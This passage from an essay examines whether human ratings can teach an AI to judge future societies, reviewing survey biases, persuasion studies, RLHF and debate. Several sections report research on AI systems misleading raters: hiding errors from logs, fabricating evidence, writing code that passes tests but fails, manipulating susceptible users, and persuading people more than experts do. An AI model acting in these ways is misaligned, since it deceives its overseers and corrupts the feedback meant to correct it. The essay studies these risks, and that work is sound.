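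Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this directly with a question from Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people rank them in that order. Participants also judged which difference was greater. People who focus on deaths will choose the step from 0% to 80%, while those who focus on the future will choose the step from 80% to 100%, because survivors of the 80% catastrophe could rebuild. The researchers randomly assigned members of the British and American public to one of five versions of the question, and Oxford students to one of two. The table gives the percentage who thought the last step was greater, among those who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

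| Version of the question | UK public (%) | US public (%) | Oxford students (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further comment | 23 | 19 | 37 |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44 | 35 | not asked |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47 | 29 | not asked |
| With a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50 | 39 | not asked |
| With a statement that the future will be wonderful | 77 | 67 | 77 |

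The jump in the last row makes sense, because participants read that survivors' descendants would live for a very long time without war, crime or depression, which is a new reason to think extinction worse. The reminder added only that a surviving humanity could have a long future, which anyone could have worked out, yet it roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. So whoever writes the descriptions decides, perhaps without noticing, whether the classifier will treat the death of everyone as slightly worse or much worse than the death of 80%.

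Longer descriptions reduce this problem but don't remove it. A page about the world government could cover prisons, schools and food and still not mention whether people are allowed to emigrate. The survey of disability weights had the same problem on a smaller scale because its description of hearing loss left out loneliness. Researchers could find that omission by asking deaf people, but nobody has lived in most of the world states that a powerful AI might consider.

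### Insensitivity to size

William Desvousges and colleagues (1992) asked people how much they would pay to stop migratory birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. Separate groups read that the measure would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, and their average answers were about $80, $78 and $88. Economists call this scope insensitivity. *Beyond ordinal scales*, a paper on farm animals in policy analysis, points out that because of it, the number of animals affected would have almost no effect on a ranking of policies by willingness to pay.

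Researchers still disagree about how far the result is an artefact of the survey. Critics noted that the questionnaire also gave the birds as a share of the population, and all three shares were small, from much less than 1% to about 2%. Respondents who went by the percentages therefore had little reason to give different amounts. Richard Carson reviewed such surveys in 1997 and found that most of those that tested for scope detected some sensitivity to it. Money is also a poor measure here, because someone who would pay $80 for 2,000 birds can't afford $8,000 for 200,000. Each group also saw only one number of birds, and people who see several sizes side by side usually put them in the right order.

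The psychologist Paul Slovic has argued since the 1990s that the problem comes from how people respond to deaths, not just from survey design. He says that deaths matter to us because of feeling, which responds strongly to one victim and weakly to additional ones, so we experience mass killings as statistics. In an experiment by Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and others, people saw more value in saving 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 than in saving the same number in a camp of 250,000. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) cites a similar experiment in which participants preferred saving 225 people out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900. That preference weakened when people reflected, which suggests that it is partly a mistake.

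Side-by-side comparisons would establish the order of outcomes, but an AI that chooses under uncertainty also needs a measure of how much worse one outcome is than another. Suppose ratings of badness grow with the number of zeros, so that a thousand deaths rate 3, a million rate 6 and a billion rate 9. A system must choose between a plan that will certainly kill a million people and one with an even chance of killing a billion or nobody. The first has an expected badness of 6 and the second 4.5, so the system chooses the second, although its expected number of deaths is 500 times greater. A seven-point scale practically forces raters to compress large differences in a similar way, and a label of "good" or "bad" doesn't record how good or bad an outcome is.

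### Judging whole worlds

Caviola and colleagues came closer than anyone else to collecting the labels that the proposal needs. In nine experiments with 5,776 people, they asked for judgements of entire populations. In one experiment, they described a world of 1,000 people, each either extremely happy, as if falling in love, or extremely unhappy, as if under torture. They asked what percentage would have to be happy for the world's existence to be better than its non-existence. Some of the 474 American participants instead judged the mix of happy and unhappy moments within each life. The average answer across both versions was about 75%, but answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points.

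Torture may be more intense than love, so another 356 people answered using a scale from −100 to +100. The required share of happy people was 72% when both groups were at the extremes, 65% when both were mild, and 82% when mild happiness had to make up for extreme suffering. These answers shift in sensible directions and suggest that people give suffering somewhat more weight than happiness.

But the extra weight disappeared when participants judged one addition at a time. In a world of a million people at 0, participants on average rated adding one person at +100 about one point above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, and adding one person at −100 about one point below it. A second study with 369 people found the same symmetry in an empty world and in a world of 10 billion.

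If 600 people at +100 and 400 at −100 are added to the neutral million, and each addition has the value that participants gave to the first, the world improves because the happy newcomers outnumber the unhappy ones by 200. But the same 1,000 people as a separate world would be only 60% happy, below the 72% that people require. Caviola and colleagues reply that a change and a final state may call for different considerations, so the answers need not contradict each other. That is fair, but a classifier that gives each state one score cannot match both answers, because the final state's score then determines the total value of the additions that led to it.

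Participants cared about both total and average welfare. Because they cared about the average, they even approved of adding suffering people to a miserable world if the newcomers suffered less than the rest. The preference for the better total grew stronger when the researchers prompted people to reflect. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, Stijn Bruers had weak confidence in the symmetry between adding happy and unhappy people, because he expected answers to depend on which other populations were available to choose from. If so, the labels would violate the dominance condition in Brown's theorem, and no single ranking would fit them.

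The largest discrepancy comes from framing the judgement as an act. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, people who considered pushing a button to create a new world wanted, on average, about 100 happy people for each unhappy one. The Center campaigns against suffering, and a few extreme answers can inflate an average ratio. For example, if nine people say 3 and one says 973, the average is 100. Still, the gap between 3 and 100 is a reason for caution about the proposed fix of having raters choose between buttons, because a person may think a world that includes torture is better than nothing and still be unwilling to create it.

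### Judging the actual world, and futures with AI

Labels of imaginary worlds can't be checked against a correct answer, but judgements of the actual world can be checked against some evidence. People seem to be badly wrong about whether morality has declined. For *The illusion of moral decline* (2023), Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert gathered decades of opinion polls. On 84% of 177 questions put to about 220,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019, a majority said that morality had declined, and polls in dozens of other countries gave similar results. Yet when pollsters asked people about the current behaviour of those around them, such as whether others had treated them with respect, the answers hardly changed over the decades.

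Mastroianni and Gilbert attribute the illusion of moral decline to people hearing more about bad behaviour than good, and to bad memories losing their emotional force faster than good ones. Their evidence has a gap, because respondents may judge their neighbours by standards that change along with behaviour, and yearly answers would stay flat if both declined together. But a decline as steep as people describe should have shown up at least slightly in answers about specific acts. A rater who believes in the decline will probably rate descriptions that resemble the present too low and descriptions of a return to the past too high. This pulls against status quo bias, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

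Recent surveys about AI collect predictions about the future more often than evaluations of it. SSRS's *Public views on being human in 2035* describes a poll of 1,005 American adults in July 2025 about 12 human capacities. For each capacity, more people expected AI to have a negative effect than a positive one over the next ten years. The Imagining the Digital Future Center, which commissioned the poll, had asked experts the same questions six months earlier and found that the public was more worried than the experts about some of the capacities. These answers are forecasts, and two people with the same forecast can still disagree about how bad the result would be.

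Anthropic's study of March 2026 used an AI interviewer to question 80,508 people in 159 countries. Its central question, as quoted in The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*, was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" This asks what people want for themselves, which may differ from what they think would be good for everyone. A reader of *My hobby running deranged surveys*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that people might want to change their own appearance or intelligence at will without thinking the world would be better if everyone could. The combined answers therefore don't show how people would judge a society in which all their wishes came true. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* comes closer to measuring such a judgement, because it asked 1,041 people in 64 countries what economic future they want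 from AI.

The Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence survey* asks people to choose between 12 kinds of civilisation from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. However, anyone who visits the website can take part, so its respondents are probably people who already think about AI. Survey answers can also be too brief. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries to a question about how an AI should behave. The answers averaged 40 words, and the median participant finished the whole questionnaire of about 20 questions in 13 minutes. The paper treats such answers as "top of mind" preferences, which seems right, and judging a civilisation takes more thought than saying how a chatbot should behave.

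### Agreement about extreme cases

A defender of the proposal can accept most of this and argue for a more modest goal. Perhaps people can't rank two decent societies consistently, but they surely know that extinction and mass torture are terrible, and a system that only avoided such outcomes would be valuable. The kidney studies support this, since agreement and stability were both near 99% when one patient had a much stronger claim. Judgements were unstable when the patients' claims were close, and extinction ought not to be a close case.

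A majority vote would label human extinction bad. If 69% of people call it bad, a panel of 101 randomly chosen raters will have a majority for "bad" more than 99.9% of the time. A classifier that vetoes every plan whose description mentions the death of all humans would therefore match the majority's label for extinction, however it judged other outcomes. It could serve as an alarm even if nobody trusted it to rank outcomes.

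The defence is weaker when an extreme evil comes with something good. In the experiment about love and torture, the average participant was prepared to call a world "overall positive" when about a quarter of its people were being tortured. Nobody would label "250 people are being tortured" as good on its own, but the happiness of the other 750 changed the verdict. A plan that reaches an AI's shortlist will usually offer some such benefit too. An alarm of this kind needs separate labels for separate features, so that torture triggers it however happy everyone else is, and people would have to decide in advance which features should trigger it regardless of the benefits.

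People may also agree that two outcomes are bad without consistently judging which is worse. Most of the British sample thought the difference between 80% dead and 100% dead was smaller than the difference between nobody dead and 80% dead, but the majority reversed when the outcomes were described differently. A system needs this comparison to choose between a small risk of extinction and a larger risk of a catastrophe that leaves survivors. The world government would not set off the alarm, because it involves no war or deaths.

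### Splitting a large judgement into smaller ones

In 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling, a way to extend human judgement. People first train AI assistants on narrow tasks that they can evaluate unaided, using a separate reward model for each task. The assistants then help people evaluate a harder task, and the resulting labels are used to train a new reward model and a more capable assistant. The process then repeats. For a predicted society, one assistant might check whether the food supply figures are consistent, and another might report how the courts treat critics. The rater would use these reports to judge the society.

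The evidence from language tasks is encouraging. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI trained a model to summarise whole books by summarising short passages, then summarising the summaries, so that people could give feedback without reading the book. About 5% of the summaries matched the quality of human ones. Models have improved greatly since, so that figure matters less than the model's typical fault, which was to list events without showing how they were connected. In 2022, another OpenAI team found that raters who could read a model's criticisms of a summary noticed about 50% more flaws.

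Older research on human estimates is more mixed. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) had 280 people estimate quantities either directly or by multiplying smaller estimates. Splitting the problem improved accuracy when the quantity was very large and uncertain, and often reduced it otherwise. A civilisation's losses are large and uncertain, so this result favours splitting questions of fact about them.

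Values are harder to label consistently, because people don't always accept what their own partial judgements imply. In Coleman and colleagues' first American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's highest priority. But when asked how likely extinction would have to be to deserve that priority, 71% named a probability above their own estimate of the risk, which implies that it should not be the highest priority. Since these percentages add up to 134, at least a third of the participants must have given both answers.

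In a later experiment with 1,000 people, the researchers first asked half of them how likely the death of a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered the median probability they required for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but did not detectably change how they ranked extinction against health care, education and other issues. With another 568 people, the researchers tested a short lesson on multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. Most of those who took the lesson solved the practice problems, and the researchers told them to use the method on the questions that followed. Their priorities were still the same as those of people who had no lesson.

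So splitting the question changed some of the partial answers but not the overall verdict, and someone must still decide which to trust. The same choice arises when people judge the 60% world both as 1,000 separate additions and as a single population. Recursive reward modelling can make each partial answer better informed, but it doesn't provide a rule for combining them. Some features of a society, such as whether anyone is allowed to object to it, may also be missing from every part.

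### Informed discussion in groups

The other aid is to give people time, balanced information and each other's arguments before they answer. In 2019, James Fishkin and colleagues gathered about 500 randomly selected American voters for a long weekend. The participants read briefing papers, talked in small moderated groups and questioned experts on five political topics. By the end, Republicans and Democrats had moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most, while a control group that stayed at home showed no comparable change. Deliberation can therefore reduce disagreement between raters, and it should reduce errors people make because they overlooked something, as in Parfit's question.

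Discussion can also increase disagreement between groups. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie gathered residents of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate policy, affirmative action and same-sex unions in groups drawn from a single city. People in Boulder became more liberal, people in Colorado Springs became more conservative, and opinions within each group became more alike. Measuring only agreement within groups would have made these discussions look successful. The contrast with Fishkin's event suggests that mixed membership and moderation matter a great deal, and without them a confident speaker may sway the whole group.

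Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) formed more than 500 mock juries from over 3,000 citizens and had them decide how much a company should pay as punishment for harming someone. The juries' awards were systematically higher than the median of what their members had written down beforehand, apparently because it is easier to argue for a larger sum than a smaller one. When raters discuss a number with no natural scale, their judgements may similarly shift in the same direction, which would add to the shared bias instead of reducing it.

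Deliberation also yields very few labels. Fishkin's 500 voters spent four days on five topics they already knew from the news, whereas Delphi's training set contained 1.7 million judgements. Getting considered verdicts on even a thousand world states would take hundreds of such events. The alternative is to train a classifier on a small number of carefully chosen cases and rely on it to generalise.

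## How persuasion changes the labels

Averaging over many raters works when they make mistakes independently, but a persuasive argument pushes them all in the same direction. Suppose 101 raters label one case, each with a 60% chance of giving the right label. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all hear an argument that lowers each rater's chance to 40%, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time.

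Confusion does far less damage than persuasion. If a badly written description lowered each rater's chance of being right to 52%, a majority of 101 raters would still be right about 66% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 90%. But if an argument pushes that chance below 50%, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

### Random errors and predictable ones

Yudkowsky relies on this difference in item 20 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute.) He writes that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors" and can be manipulated. A learner that fits their ratings faithfully will learn the errors too, because a function that includes them predicts the ratings better.

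If raters wrongly approve of 90% of the bad acts that come with a confident excuse, training will push a classifier's scores for these acts towards 0.9, because its output estimates the share of raters who would approve.

Zack Davis, who writes on LessWrong, objects that neural networks can learn from much worse labels than these. Networks have been trained to recognize handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. He asks why biased ratings should lead to catastrophe when this evidence suggests only a small loss of performance.

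Some arithmetic explains the digit result. If an image of a 3 has one correct label and twenty random ones spread evenly over the ten digits, "3" appears three times on average and every other digit twice, so the network's best guess is still 3. But if all twenty noisy labels were "8", the network would learn to call every 3 an 8. Davis himself says that the correct label must be slightly more common than the most common wrong one for the network to learn the right answer.

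His objection therefore holds when raters are careless, or when they are biased but most of them still judge that kind of case correctly. Yudkowsky's claim applies to recognisable kinds of case that most raters get wrong in the same way. A classifier can learn the wrong rule for those cases even if 98% of the labels are correct, and the other 2% may be the cases where somebody had a reason to persuade the raters. Yudkowsky's further conclusion, that maximising the ratings would kill the raters, also requires a system that comes to pursue the rating itself.

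Davis also argues that a language model gets most of its abilities from predicting text, and that human feedback then adjusts it only a little. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model. This is a good reason not to expect a chatbot to start threatening its raters, but it is less reassuring about subtler influence, because the human text a model learns from is full of examples of how to win an argument with a weak case.

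### How far AI can move people

For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. The most effective instruction, to provide facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points on average. Telling a model to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than a point.

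The team also trained a reward model to predict how far each reply would change the listener's opinion, then had the chatbot send the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidates. With open models, this added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3 and slightly lowered the share of accurate claims. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most effective methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the inaccuracy may be a by-product of producing so many claims.

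Current AI models are more persuasive than human experts, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several groups, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research and could win bonuses, but the AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than they did. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

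In the same study, 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various human persuaders. If 60 of 100 raters initially call the world government bad and 40 call it good, and 48% of the first group switch while nobody in the second does, about 69 will call it good, reversing the majority label. The rates for human persuaders would also reverse it, but by smaller margins. Some people may have switched because of the ordinary wavering seen in the kidney studies, so this calculation probably exaggerates the effect of the arguments.

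Most of the effect fades. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. But raters usually give their labels right after reading the material, when the effect is largest.

AI can also change what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Checking whether raters' stated beliefs have shifted might therefore miss a change in what they are willing to approve or sign.

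In 2023, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl gave 767 Americans advice from ChatGPT on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT had argued for both answers on different occasions, and participants' verdicts tended to follow the advice they read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have reached the same verdict without the advice. Landes, Francis and Everett drew a more moderate conclusion from a 2026 experiment, that people defer to moral advice from AI but not blindly.

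Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg showed in 2012 that people can defend a moral view they had just rejected, without hearing any argument for it. They gave 160 people in Sweden a questionnaire on a clipboard that secretly reversed the wording of two statements after participants had marked their answers. For example, a statement that governments should forbid mass surveillance of email became one that they should permit it. When asked to explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and about half of all participants argued clearly for the opposite of their original view. This suggests that asking raters to justify their labels is a weak check on whether the labels reflect stable values.

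None of these experiments asked people to judge a whole society. Disarmament and surveillance are large-scale subjects, but people who sign a petition or endorse a policy are still judging one measure. I expect judgements of unfamiliar societies to be easier to change, because raters have less knowledge to help them resist a bad argument. The debater study offers some support for this. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Agreement that extinction is bad may be harder to change.

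### Raters who see only part of what happened

A system can also mislead raters without making an argument. In a 2017 experiment, researchers used human judgements of short video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so it looked to raters as if it was grasping the ball.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. In its main example, an AI assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, stopping without an attempt 0, a logged failure −5, and a hidden failure −6, because nobody knows to fix it. If the installation works half the time and the assistant logs everything, trying is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5, so the assistant ought to try.

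The assistant can also run the command with error messages kept out of the log. This lowers the true average to 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 6 = 0. After a hidden failure, however, the log looks the same as if the assistant had stopped without trying. A rater who thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure values that log at −0.2 × 6 = −1.2. On average she rates the assistant's behaviour at 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 2.4, so training on her ratings teaches it to hide errors. Hiding errors would stop improving its average rating only if she thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 83%.

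Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure, using the fact that

average rating = true value + average overestimation − average underestimation.

Deceptive inflating means behaving in a way that increases the rater's overestimation, compared with some alternative behaviour, while earning at least as high a rating. In the example, hiding errors raises average overestimation from 0 to 2.4. Overjustification means reducing the rater's underestimation while doing worse in reality. Suppose the installation always works but the log records only errors, and the rater thinks a log with no errors has only a 10% chance of meaning success. She then rates the installation 0.6, although its true value is 6. Printing a long report of the success wastes her time and lowers the true value to 5, but she rates it 5 instead of 0.6, so training favours the report.

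The paper's main theorem follows from the equation. If the highest-rated behaviour isn't truly the best, it must involve more overestimation than the best behaviour, less underestimation, or both. Telling raters to be suspicious doesn't solve the problem. An assistant that correctly decides not to attempt a hopeless installation leaves the same log as one that hid a failed attempt, so a suspicious rater rates it lower, which may push the assistant to make attempts that aren't worthwhile.

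A better remedy is for the learning algorithm to model what the rater believed when she gave each rating. Lang and colleagues prove that this sometimes recovers the true values completely. It fails when a success produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, because the ratings then determine only an average of the two values. The algorithm may then assign far too much value to the success with suppression. The published version of their paper adds experiments that support both the concern and some of the possible remedies.

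Raters of world states would nearly always have to rely on a report, because nobody can look at a predicted society directly. Suppose an AI reports that there have been no wars or protests under the world government for 50 years, but leaves out the prisons. The label can be wrong even if every sentence in the report is true. If training rewards reports that earn good labels, the AI will tend to leave the prisons out.

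### Models that learn to convince their raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect under fairly ordinary training. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that score well on a reward model fitted to human judgements. The researchers applied it to two language models of about 7 billion parameters, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. People then judged whether outputs from before and after training were correct. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

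| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Rater error, before → after (%) | Wrong outputs approved, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Questions, reward from general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | up 18.3 points |

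The models barely improved at the tasks themselves, so people were mostly approving more wrong outputs. In the first row, raters' accuracy fell from 57% to 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing. That drop is close to the one that reversed the majority of 101 raters, although these figures average over many questions and the majority could still be right on some of them.

Nobody had told the models to mislead. The question-answering model learned to invent or select evidence and to build consistent arguments for false answers. The programming model learned to write less readable code that passed the raters' own tests but failed on harder cases. The conditions favoured this outcome, since raters had only three minutes to check an answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and the programming reward counted only the two easiest tests. But someone judging a predicted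 civilisation would be in a worse position, because she would have no passage to check, even with more time.

A few susceptible raters may be enough to teach a model to manipulate. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, of whom only 2% responded well to manipulation. The models learned to recognise those users and manipulate them, while treating the rest normally. A check of the models' average behaviour would have missed most of the manipulation.

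Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, describe how labels can be changed without anyone holding a false belief. They deliberately built a model that gave both good answers that mentioned "AI" and poor answers that didn't to certain prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, and a smaller survey of people gave similar results. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time. But in the training data the better answer usually contained the word, and the comparisons didn't record why an answer won.

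After training on these comparisons, the share of answers with the keyword rose from 19% to nearly 100%, despite the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. The researchers also produced weaker effects for nine other biases by generating up to 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. These biases included militarism, self-preservation and the promotion of Coca-Cola.

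The same could happen with plans for society. Suppose a model writes detailed, well-argued plans for a world government but vague plans for a freer world. Sensible raters will prefer the better-written plans, and the reward model may learn from their labels to favour world government. It would then have learned the wrong lesson about which world is better, even if the raters correctly judged which plan was better written.

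Hahm and colleagues engineered the link between quality and bias, and say it is an open question whether such a link arises in normal training. The link would not have to be strong or common to increase bias, though. Bias still grew when the biased answers were only slightly better, and when just 5% of the comparisons paired a good biased answer with a poor unbiased one. It did not grow when the two kinds of answer were equally good.

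### Whether arguments corrupt a label or improve it

Some labels, though, improve when raters hear a good argument. In the experiment on Parfit's question, the reminder about the long-term consequences of extinction was true and relevant, and many participants had apparently not thought of those consequences. A rule that discarded every label given after an argument would discard the answers given after the reminder and keep the less informed ones.

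The size of a change in opinion doesn't show whether it was an improvement. In the debater study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People also felt they had learned as much from the inaccurate ones, and their sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (a correlation of 0.05). We therefore can't use raters' own reports to tell instruction from manipulation.

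One possible test would give matched groups of raters the strongest arguments for opposite conclusions. Suppose half the raters approve of a world state beforehand. If 75% approve after hearing the case for it and 25% after hearing the case against, the label depends mainly on who chose the argument. A plain fact, such as the existence of the prisons, should still lower approval after the other side has replied. The test would also flag some honest arguments on questions where people are undecided, but raters probably shouldn't be settling those questions with a single label.

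Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argued in 2018 that human values may fail in the same ways as trained classifiers. New technology could put people in situations so unfamiliar that their moral reactions become close to random. Even an AI that sincerely tried to find out what people most want could end up searching for inputs that trick them into approval. He also argued that manipulating people is easier than protecting them from manipulation, because it is much easier to measure whether a system has convinced somebody than whether it has helped her think better. The persuasion reward model from the 2025 experiments could be trained on before-and-after ratings, but no comparable score exists for moral insight.

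In 2024, Carroll and colleagues examined a related problem, that standard alignment methods assume people's preferences are fixed. Suppose a rater values her present society at 6 and the world government at 1. After a year of conversations with an AI, she values them at 5 and 9. If the AI serves her original values, it should leave society alone. If it serves her later values, it has reason to change both her mind and the world, because she would then live in a society she rates at 9 instead of 6. Averaging the two sets of values gives 5.5 for the present society and 5 for the world government, but a slightly more persuasive AI could reverse that order.

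The researchers compared eight ways of defining what an AI should aim for when it can influence preferences. Each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was too cautious. For example, a rule that allows only changes a person endorses both before and after would rule out some education, because people often resist an idea until they understand it. There may be no neutral way to choose which version of a person the labels should represent. The proposal still requires a choice, and whoever decides when to collect labels and what raters read beforehand makes much of it.

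### Fixed labels and separated raters

The simplest defence is static labelling, in which raters finish before the system's training begins, so it can't influence them. This keeps the process that Wen and colleagues studied from affecting the labels, and it lets the organisers check each description for omissions. But raters can still be influenced elsewhere, and millions of people now discuss politics with chatbots. If the remaining effect of such conversations is only about 2 points, it will change the majority answer only on nearly tied questions.

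The drawback is that people can't correct the classifier on outcomes missing from the fixed set, the way they corrected Delphi+. A developer who refuses all feedback on the system's outputs has to rely much more on the classifier's judgement of unfamiliar cases.

A system can still favour biased answers when its labels are protected. Hahm and colleagues tested four reward models trained separately from their biased model. All four scored answers without the keyword higher when the content was otherwise similar. The share of biased answers still rose when these reward models were used to select from several candidates, because the biased answers were better in other respects. In a version where the model mixed good biased answers with poor unbiased ones on all prompts, the keyword appeared in 45% of single answers and 97% of answers selected from 16 by a reward model trained on its comparisons.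 With 16 candidates, there was nearly always at least one good answer, and it usually contained the keyword.

Technical repairs helped only partly. Repeated rounds of feedback eventually slowed the bias's growth, but the answers also improved more slowly. Two reward models designed to resist such errors had the same trade-off, and a third hardly slowed the bias's growth. A method for detecting the problem raised false alarms on 56% of unaffected prompts. Wen and colleagues found that another detector, which reads a model's internal activity, almost perfectly identified a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did no better than chance on models that had learned to mislead by themselves.

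Keeping raters from interacting with the system protects against persuasion less than static labelling does, but it allows some feedback on new outputs. Raters could read short written reports and never converse with the model. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. In the debater study, holding the AI to human length and speed cut its advantage by about 4 points, but it was still as persuasive as a well-prepared champion debater. Raters can't be fully independent of the system if it is the only source of information about a future society.

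### Debate between models

Debate is a training method meant to ensure that raters who hear a persuasive argument also hear the other side. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so training both systems to win would push them towards honesty.

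In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two language models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who hadn't read the story chose between them. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were real. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without help. For weaker language models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, the opposite of what Wen and colleagues found.

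Wen and colleagues trained one of their reward models on human evaluations from the Khan project, which makes the two studies especially interesting to compare. In Wen's experiment, a model learned to make a single case convincing, with no opponent to answer it. In a debate, an opponent can easily answer a fabricated quotation or a selective argument. This suggests that the lack of an opponent causes much of the harm, although the two studies also differed in their models and in what the judges could read.

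Later results are less uniform. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with language models as judges. Debate did better than advice from a single model that might be arguing for the wrong answer. It also did better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had read a text that the judge had not, but the results of that comparison were mixed on other tasks. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues tested human judges on disputed claims about COVID-19. Judges were about 10% more accurate after a debate than after hearing from one AI adviser, and the benefit was greater for people who started with mainstream beliefs than for sceptics.

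All of these tasks have a correct answer that the researchers could use to score the judges. Debate could help with the factual part of a label in the same way. One model might claim that dissent ended because people were content, and the other could point to the prisons. Once both sides agree on the facts, raters still have to decide how much peace is worth compared with freedom, and quoting a passage won't settle that. Both models may also fail to mention the freedom to object, for example if they were trained on data in which critics of governments appear mainly as troublemakers, and the raters might never notice the omission.

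## How learned judgement extends beyond its training cases

Even if the labels are sound, because nobody manipulated the raters and every description was fair, the learning algorithm still has to generalise from the labelled cases to new ones. Many functions fit the same labels but score new cases differently.

The number of such functions depends on how the labelled cases differ from one another. If safety and freedom rise and fall together in every case, as in the earlier example, the labels don't show how a rater weighs them. A single case that breaks this pattern can be enough to work out the weights. Suppose the rater's score is w × safety + (1 − w) × freedom, and she gives 7 to a society with 8 for safety and 3 for freedom. Then 8w + 3(1 − w) = 7, so w is 0.8, and the world government, with 10 for safety and 0 for freedom, scores 8.

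One unusual case settled the matter only because we assumed a weighted sum. She might also subtract 10 from any society whose freedom falls below 1. Her label for that society would stay the same, but the world government would score −2. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026), a theoretical paper on how features vary with described attributes, reaches a similar conclusion for a broad family of models. Observed cases reveal a concept only along the directions in which they differ, and agreement on them extends to unseen cases only under assumptions that connect the two. A neural network always has some such assumptions built in, but nobody writes them down.

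### Having a concept and aiming at it

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a 2023 dialogue, Eli Tyre and John Wentworth disagree about how much an AI can learn from examples. Tyre imagines giving a powerful AI a trillion examples of situations he would call happy, such as picnics and reading on a rainy day, along with near misses such as a camping trip that somebody hated. The AI won't learn his exact concept of happiness, but he doesn't have an exact one. He wants the examples to leave open only questions that don't matter to him. He would be content if the AI also counted people who run as software on a computer as happy, but horrified if it counted bodies that go through the motions of having fun while nobody experiences anything. He suggests that enough examples could bound the concept on every dimension that matters without defining it exactly.

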